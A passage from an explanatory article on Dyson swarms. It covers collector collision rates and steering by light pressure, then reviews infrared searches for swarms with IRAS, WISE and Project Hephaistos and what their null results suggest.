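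Peters's partial swarm would do better, with each collector lasting a little over two years on average before a collision. In a swarm at the Earth's distance that covered only a millionth of the sphere, the average would be about 160,000 years. But a swarm of a billion such collectors would still have thousands of collisions a year (author's calculations).

Builders would avoid random orbits and could place collectors in belts that never cross, like the planets' orbits. Even then, the planets' gravity and the uneven push of sunlight would gradually shift the belts, and Lacki finds that orbits could begin to cross within some millions of years, so the swarm would need steering for as long as anyone wanted to use it.

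Armstrong and Sandberg regard steering as a minor difficulty because the collectors have so much energy. Collectors could also steer without fuel by tilting against the sunlight. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector weighing 1.2 kg per square metre could change its speed this way by roughly 100 metres a second each year. A mirror weighing about 1.5 grams per square metre could hover on light pressure alone, without orbiting (author's calculations). Steering therefore looks feasible in normal operation. The greater danger is a widespread failure of the guidance system, since a dense swarm might have only days or weeks to recover.

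### Searches around other stars

A swarm would dim its star's visible light and add infrared, as Dyson predicted. Astronomers could not search the whole sky for this signature until the IRAS satellite surveyed it in the 1980s. According to Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008), Richard Carrigan later searched the IRAS data on about 250,000 sources across 96% of the sky for objects at 100 to 600 K. Wright reports that Carrigan found four good candidates and concluded that all were probably distant red giants, which are old stars often surrounded by dust.

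In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues used NASA's WISE satellite to look for galaxies full of swarms, which would indicate Type III civilisations. Among about 100,000 galaxies, they found none in which more than 85% of the starlight came out as mid-infrared heat. About 50 had unusually strong infrared emission, but dust warmed by young stars can also produce that.

Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for partial swarms around single stars. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported seven candidates from about five million stars, all of them red dwarfs. Another team soon found radio sources close to three of the seven. These are probably dusty galaxies far behind the stars, and their infrared light would make the stars seem to emit more infrared than they do.

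No search has confirmed a swarm. In their 2026 review, Vidal and colleagues recommend looking more generally for objects that do not fit known natural types, because aliens may not build what people expect.

The lack of confirmed swarms is weak evidence about whether anyone could build one. Intelligent life may be very rare, or civilisations may have no use for so much power. Lacki adds that abandoned swarms would probably destroy themselves quickly by astronomical standards, so few might be visible even if many once existed.

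Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now, which makes the lack of any sign of them more puzzling. If swarms and probes are as easy to build as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, not finding any is some evidence against technological civilisations being common. It could also mean that swarms and probes are harder to build than the calculations imply, and the surveys are consistent with both explanations.

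The surveys would also miss small swarms. Project Hephaistos modelled swarms that cover at least a tenth of their star. A civilisation around a Sun-like star that used a million times as much power as humanity does now would need only about one part in 19 million of the star's light (author's calculation), far too little for any of these searches to detect.
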